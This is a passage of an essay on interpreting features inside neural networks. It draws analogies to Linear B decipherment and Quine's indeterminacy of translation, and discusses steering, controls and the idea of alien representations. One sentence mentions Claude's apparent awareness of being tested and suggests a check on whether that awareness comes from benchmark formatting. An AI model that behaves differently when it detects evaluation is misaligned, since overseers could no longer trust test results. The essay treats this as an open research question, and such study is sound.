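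Unseen evidence is only useful if it differs enough from the evidence used to write the label. Zhang and colleagues' rule for the *b* feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary. The held-out tokens evidently included too few cases where the rule fails.

With an alien representation, all the candidate labels would be human concepts, so even the best one would be wrong. If unrelated labels score about equally well, that might suggest that none of them fits. Comparing labels can also reveal that a score doesn't measure whether they are true. The natural language autoencoder trained on false descriptions reconstructed activations about as well as the normal one, so good reconstruction couldn't show that either one's descriptions were true.

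A control can rule out one explanation without providing another. The "notably dusty" control showed that the shifts around the weekday circle were not specific to time, but Gupta and colleagues still can't say what, if anything, the shifts represent.

The result of an intervention can depend on the layer at which researchers make it. When Gupta and colleagues steered around the weekday circle at layer 2, the output changed in sudden steps. When they steered at layer 28, near the end of the network, the output changed smoothly. Earlier researchers had taken this kind of smooth change as a sign that the circle was continuous.

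Interventions are more convincing when the explanation predicts something unexpected. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that the attention heads Haiku uses to find the last line break also respond to "@@", a marker in records of code changes. So they inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, and it disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and nearly all of the few that seriously disrupted the prediction were related to code. Someone who thought these heads responded only to line breaks would have had no reason to try "@@".

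Allowing the answer "none of these" leaves room for an alien representation, but a feature that is only noise would get the same answer. The other checks can help tell the two apart. A feature would be a serious candidate for an alien representation if no human label fitted it, if it appeared in separately trained dictionaries but not in a random network, and if removing it changed the output in a consistent way. Even then, someone might later find a name for it, as happened with "flipped" in Othello-GPT and with ρ-sets in the networks trained on groups.

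### Where decipherment differs

Scribes wrote the Linear B tablets for other people to read, so the signs meant things that people wanted to record. Kober could expect grammar and totals, and Blegen could compare words with drawings of pots. A network's internal patterns, however, have no intended reader. If networks converge on human concepts anyway, which researchers dispute, this difference matters less.

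A language model takes in human text and produces more of it. Even if a pattern inside the model has no name, researchers can record which texts activate it and how the output changes when they remove it, which they can't do for an undeciphered script like Linear A.

Decipherers often have little new text to test their readings on. Ventris had to wait for Blegen's excavation to test his Linear B sound values on new tablets, and the Phaistos Disc has only 241 signs. Interpretability researchers can make as many inputs as they like, as Gurnee and colleagues did by rewrapping prose. This helps less with an alien representation, because researchers have to guess which inputs would activate it.

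When Ventris was deciphering Linear B, he couldn't make a scribe at Pylos count one more pot and see which sign changed. Researchers can come close to doing that with a neural network by steering it, which means changing its activations and observing how its output changes. However, steering can produce activations that would never occur in normal use, such as a point halfway between the network's representations of Monday and Tuesday, and the network's response to these may reveal little about how it normally works.

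Bennett had trouble deciding which marks were the same sign, but there was a right answer because the scribes had learned a fixed set. An SAE's features, by contrast, depend on the size of its dictionary and can change from one training run to the next, so a researcher may be trying to name something that the SAE constructed and the network never used.

### Could one label survive every check?

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist studying a language unrelated to any she knows. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But whenever a rabbit is in view, so are its attached parts and a brief stage of its life, and she can't tell these apart by pointing. She could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but she would first have to translate the word for "same", and she could translate it in a way that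 makes the answers fit "rabbit part" as well.

Quine concluded that two systems of translation could both fit everything speakers are disposed to say and still conflict. He thought there would then be no fact about which was right. The linguist chooses "rabbit" because she would divide up the scene that way herself, much as the explainer chose "weddings".

Most of the earlier mistakes were more ordinary than this. The labels "coffee" and "words containing coff" give different predictions for "coffin", and "black" and "mine" give different predictions whenever white is about to move, so more evidence could show which label fits better. The same may be true of Claude's apparent awareness of being tested. If it is a response to benchmark formatting, it should disappear in a test without that formatting.

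Quine's problem arises when two labels agree on every possible input and under every intervention, as "mine" and "the color about to place a disc" do in Othello-GPT.

Interpretability researchers have evidence that Quine's linguist lacks, because they can look inside the network. That evidence gave them a reason to prefer the label "mine" to "black". But "mine" and "the color about to place a disc" describe the same direction, so no check could rule out one and keep the other. The choice between them doesn't affect predictions of what the network will do, though it can affect what people believe about the network.

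Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim conceded that people may be able to describe anything by combining existing words. Suppose a page of English picks out exactly the passages that activate the wedding feature, including any that nobody has collected yet, and also predicts what happens when researchers steer the feature. By Quine's standard, the page would be as good a translation as a single word, so the representation would be alien only in the sense that its English translation is a page long.
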